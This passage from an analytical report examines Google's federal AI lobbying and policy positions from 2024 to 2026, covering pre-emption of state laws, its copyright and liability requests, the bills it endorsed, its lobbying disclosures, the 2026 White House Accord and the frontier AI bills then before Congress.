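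Google's Kent Walker said more about regulation. In *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, published that June, Walker (2024) opposed a single AI regulator, arguing that there is no "Department of Engines" either. He preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, with technical help from a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He wanted new laws to fill gaps in existing ones. On copyright, he wanted AI developers to be free to learn from public data unless a website's owner opts out in a machine-readable form.

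This is much more definite than anything Pichai is known to have said at the forum. Parts of it match the roadmap, but the two differ over when the government should step in. Walker wanted the government to focus on a system's outputs and intervene "at points of actual harm". The senators were considering rules based on a model's capabilities, possibly with a compulsory evaluation before release. Walker welcomed the roadmap without mentioning this difference.

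### The bills Google backed, and what Congress passed

In the same article, Walker endorsed five bills that the roadmap mentions. PYMNTS named two of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act. The other three were probably the CREATE AI Act and the last two in this table, because the roadmap names six bills and supports only one section of the sixth, a study of gaps in financial regulation.

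| Bill | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Put the federal AI safety institute into law | Senate committee approved it in 2024; House committee approved a related bill in June 2026 |
| AI Grand Challenges Act | Fund prizes for AI research | Expired; a June 2026 House draft had a similar programme |
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers computing power and data | Expired; House committee approved a new version in June 2026 |
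| Small Business Technological Advancement Act | Let small firms spend federally backed loans on software and cloud services | Expired in January 2025 |
| Workforce DATA Act | Measure automation's effect on jobs | Expired in January 2025 |

None of these bills would have restricted what Google could build or sell, and the small business bill would have helped its customers pay for cloud services. The roadmap named no bill that put duties on AI developers, so Walker could not have endorsed one from it. The bills also had wide support. Axios (2024) reported that TechNet, a technology lobbying group, endorsed seven AI bills that September, including the CREATE AI and AI Grand Challenges Acts.

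Congress passed none of the five, nor the emergency spending, before its term ended in January 2025. The CREATE AI Act's new version cleared a House committee by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), but it is still far from becoming law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) described another bill at the same stage, which would give the federal AI standards office (the renamed safety institute) a basis in law.

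The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, is the clearest case of Congress enacting something the roadmap favoured. It bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms such as Google's YouTube to remove them. The roadmap had supported considering legislation on the subject, but the Act corresponds to none of Pichai's four requests. It was the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's June 2026 tracker of selected AI bills (Steptoe, 2026), though smaller AI provisions may have passed in the annual defence and spending laws.

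Google is not known to have publicly opposed any federal AI bill in 2024. Walker complained instead about the states, where he counted more than 600 AI bills. He asked for "truly national approaches" but did not explicitly ask Congress to override state laws.

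## Google's federal lobbying, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 Google explicitly asked the federal government to override state AI laws, which Kent Walker had stopped short of doing nine months earlier. The request was in a 12-page filing, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), which Google sent to the Trump administration while officials were preparing the AI Action Plan, a statement of the president's AI policy. The filing is public in full, unlike Pichai's remarks at the forum, and is far more detailed.

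### What Google asked for in the AI Action Plan filing

Google's tone had changed since 2023, when Pichai was calling AI too important not to regulate. Google now complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the harm misguided regulation could do. It was probably writing partly for the new administration, which had made American dominance in AI its goal. Google quoted that goal on the first page.

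Google's first detailed request concerned energy. It said a possible shortage of new power was the main near-term limit on building AI infrastructure, and cited a projection that AI data centres' power demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. It wanted faster permits, more transmission lines and government help with the risk of investing in new kinds of generation. Its research requests were quicker funding, prize competitions, partnerships with national laboratories, and more computing power and data for scientists. It also wanted the government to release its datasets, partly so that companies could train models on them.

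Google had expanded Pichai's 2023 request for more AI in government into a detailed list of procurement changes. It wanted agencies to accept each other's security approvals, clear cloud and AI services faster, and stop adding special purchasing requirements just because a product contains AI. It also wanted action against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices" and less reliance on older, insecure suppliers. Google named no company, but it probably meant Microsoft, whose licensing terms it had complained about to European regulators in 2024. More competition would help Google and might well help taxpayers too. More cautiously, Google asked the government to keep its existing limits and risk-management rules for AI in national security.

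On copyright, Google wanted fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission, to cover training AI on publicly available material. It argued that this would not significantly affect rightsholders and would spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because rightsholders would be paid through those negotiations. The copyright passage does not repeat Walker's 2024 offer to let website owners opt out.

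Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step should be liable for it, so a developer should not be liable for misuse by customers or end users. That is reasonable when, for example, a hospital uses a general-purpose model for a task its developer never foresaw. But by the same rule, a developer should be liable for flaws that only it can find or fix, and the filing contains little about those.

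Google opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy a product or show attackers how to get past its protections. It preferred model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model and its limits, and which most large developers already published. It wanted the government to be able to test the most capable models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, through voluntary evaluations led by the Commerce Department. Under an arrangement Google called "test once, run everywhere", foreign governments would accept the American results, which would save Google from repeating the tests in every country where it sells.

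Google gave less space to its two remaining 2023 requests. It supported AI education and retraining, and asked agencies to use their existing immigration powers "where practicable" to help companies recruit experts. It did not ask for higher visa caps.

### Federal pre-emption, from the moratorium to the 2026 drafts

In the filing, Google asked the administration to support federal pre-emption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models", meaning the most capable ones. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made similar requests, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The trade group TechNet specifically suggested a moratorium on state legislation.

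In spring 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. Perrigo and Chow (2025) described how it failed in the Senate in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*. Its supporters first tied it to money from a $500 million infrastructure programme to satisfy the rules for budget bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety and people's rights over their own name and likeness. Critics on the left and right attacked that version too, and she abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

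Perrigo and Chow counted Google among the companies that had argued for blocking state regulation, and the March filing supports this. But Google had asked for a national framework covering frontier models. The moratorium contained no such framework and, as the Center for American Progress pointed out, would have blocked most AI laws of any kind in the states it applied to. The filing is therefore good evidence that Google wanted pre-emption, but weaker evidence that it wanted this moratorium.

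Pichai himself argued for national AI regulation on "Fox News Sunday" at the end of November 2025, most likely on the 30th. He said more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures, and asked how American companies could cope with such varied rules and "compete with countries like China". He wanted the country to "get the balance right" between innovation and guardrails, which he said was "better done at the national level" (Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China*). In that account, he did not say what the national rules should contain.

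Pre-emption was already in dispute that month. Trump had just demanded "one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and opponents in Congress were writing letters against a planned executive order. Pichai was therefore supporting the general aim of an existing campaign, though he is not known to have endorsed the order itself.

In December 2025 Congress dropped pre-emption from the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed the order, which directed White House officials to recommend legislation that would override conflicting state laws (The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The resulting framework was released in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that it would shield developers from lawsuits, avoid compulsory licences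 for training data and create no new rulemaking agency. All three points suit Google, and the first two resemble requests in its filing. Much of the industry wanted the same things, so the resemblance is no better evidence of Google's influence than the Senate roadmap was.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their draft Great American AI Act would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, explained that in exchange, developers of frontier models would have faced mandatory outside audits, reporting requirements and possible civil penalties. Days later, Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026)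 reported that Blackburn, who had brought down the moratorium, was leading separate talks to pair pre-emption with bills on children's online safety and deepfakes.

Trade associations to which Google belongs commented publicly on the June draft. NetChoice called it commendable, while TechNet said more cautiously that it should help advance the debate. Each association speaks for many companies, and members sometimes disagree with its positions. Google lobbied on the draft but is not known to have said publicly whether it supported the bill.

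### The argument over one national rule

Google's case is strongest for the models it named in the filing. A developer usually trains a frontier model once and releases it across the country, so one strict state can in effect set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. The federal government also knows more than any state about weapons and cyberattacks. Pichai's point about China is weaker. Most bills never become law, so a count of 1,000 bills is a poor measure of what companies must obey, and he gave no example of a state law that had slowed Google down.

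Perrigo and Chow noted that many critics of the moratorium objected that Congress might put nothing in place of the state laws, since it had passed no significant new technology rules in decades. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the large technology companies, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). She meant that states could no longer go further than the federal government, even if it did very little.

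Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) makes a more technical objection, which applies directly to Google's narrower request. The advocacy group argues that limiting pre-emption to the "development" of models would not limit it much. Companies make a model safe mostly during training, as they acknowledge in their own safety frameworks, including Google DeepMind's. Almost any rule about how a model must behave is therefore also a rule about how to develop it, and a company could ask a court to strike it down on those grounds. Careful drafting might reduce this problem, but people who had studied the June draft already disagreed about its reach. The Washington Examiner reported that certain state transparency laws would survive, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the draft would largely prohibit states from regulating AI developers.

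There is also some evidence that companies can operate under state rules. In a November 2025 letter opposing pre-emption, Rep. Matsui's office (2025) quoted favorable comments by OpenAI and Meta on California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic had endorsed. The letter did not quote Google. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that Google was helping to write state laws while pushing for loopholes. A company that does this may still sincerely prefer one national rule, but it has some influence over the state rules it faces.

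Even if the patchwork argument is right, it supports a uniform rule, not necessarily a light one, because a strict federal law would solve the problem just as well. In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to add more. Letting states add more would leave some of the patchwork in place, which is a real drawback. Whether it is acceptable depends mostly on how far one trusts Congress to pass a good law and keep it up to date.

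### Sales to the government and help for workers

By the end of 2025 the federal government was using Google's AI far more than when Pichai spoke at the forum. In July the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In August the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that agencies could buy a version of Gemini, Google's AI model, for 47 cents per agency. The Pentagon launched an AI service for its staff in December, with Gemini as the first model.

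Neither price shows how much Google earned. The $200 million was a ceiling, and 47 cents was nearly free, presumably so that agencies would come to depend on the product before the price rose. The 2023 summary left open whether "government" included the armed forces. By the time of these sales it did, and Google's filing had explicitly asked for easier procurement by the defence and intelligence agencies.

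Pichai spoke at a White House meeting on AI education on 4 September 2025. He said that $150 million of Google's three-year, $1 billion commitment to American education and job training would go to grants for AI education and digital wellbeing. The money was Google's own, as with his 2017 pledge in Pittsburgh. Google also offered its AI tools to every American high school, which would help students and introduce them early to its products.

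The following year, Anne Wall, Google's head of federal government affairs, endorsed 24 bills in *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition*, eight of which were added on 11 June 2026. Some would measure how AI affects jobs. One of these, from Senator Mark Warner and forum co-host Senator Mike Rounds, would create a commission on the future economy. Other bills would support apprenticeships, AI teaching in schools, or tax-free Pell grants, the federal aid for poorer students. The rest would encourage people and small businesses to use AI.

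This is much more specific than "a workforce transition agenda". Wall also wrote that policy should favour tools that "empower rather than replace workers". But Google described the bills as ways to measure, train and encourage adoption. It did not mention giving employees or unions a say in how an employer introduces AI, which Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO had wanted in 2023.

### What the lobbying disclosures show

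Companies that lobby Congress must report each quarter how much they spent and which bills and issues they lobbied on. Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks these filings, recorded $3.17 million for Google's lobbying subsidiary in the second quarter of 2025, when the moratorium was before Congress. The figure was $3.35 million in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.86 million in the first quarter of 2026. These sums cover everything Google lobbies on, from online advertising to undersea cables, so they can't show how much it spent on lobbying about AI.

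Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than Google or any other large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026.

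Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 lists the Great American AI Act, the CREATE AI Act, an AI whistleblower bill, several bills on chatbots and children, and others on chip exports, copyright and data centres' electricity use. It also lists at least 23 of the 24 workforce bills. Almost none of those were in the company's report for the last quarter of 2025, so Google backed its public endorsements with lobbying. High-skilled immigration and H-1B reform appear in both reports, but the number of lobbyists named for them fell from three to one. This could mean the issue had become less of a priority, though one quarter is weak evidence.

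A lobbying disclosure lists the bills a company lobbied on, but not whether it supported or opposed them. Google's 2026 list of labour and competition issues includes, in the same form, the workforce bills it publicly endorsed and a bill aimed at "advertising middlemen". Google is the largest company in that business and has a strong interest in defending it. A company may also lobby for one clause of a bill and against another, or only ask for a change in wording.

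Google listed the One Big Beautiful Bill in its lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was lobbying on the moratorium, which the Senate had removed months before. The law also changed how companies deduct research costs, which Google listed as a tax issue in the same report.

### The Accord and the bills of December 2026

On 29 September 2026 Pichai and the heads of other AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies joined. They promised internal risk reviews, outside evaluators and independent reviews by their boards. The Indian news agency IANS noted in *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) that the Accord created no regulator or legally enforceable standards. Trump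 called it "morally binding" and "all self-regulating".

Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential" and said the president had asked the industry "to step up". He also compared the new processes to the financial controls that large corporations use. The comparison is useful, but it also supports having a law and a regulator, which he may not have intended. American law requires public companies to have those controls, and a regulator oversees the outside auditors who check their accounts. The Accord has outside checks but no such law or regulator.

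In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hiring auditors is a firmer commitment than the practices Google described to senators in 2023, because an outsider will review the work, but it is still voluntary.

Congress was considering much stronger proposals. Hashim and colleagues compared three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Google is not known to have taken a public position on any of them. Its 2025 filing gives some idea of where it might object, although its position could have changed since.

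| Proposal | What it would do | Google's closest position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations would verify models; no binding federal safety standards | Supported voluntary federal evaluations and a private evaluation industry |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Opposed "regulatory checkpoints" on model development, in a passage about foreign governments |
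| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside companies; developers would be liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Opposed liability for customers' misuse; wanted responsibility to follow control |

The FRONTIER Act looks easiest for Google to accept. The MONITOR Act would introduce licensing, and Pichai's 2023 view on that is also unknown. It is harder to tell whether Google would accept the liability clause in the SAFE AI draft. Google objected to being held liable for what customers do with its models, but this clause concerns what a model does unintentionally, which its developer may well have had the most control over.

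None of the three would override stronger state laws, so none would give Google the single national rule it had been asking for since March 2025. If Google lobbied on the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI draft in December, it should name them in its next quarterly report, due in January 2027, but it won't have to state whether it supported or opposed them.
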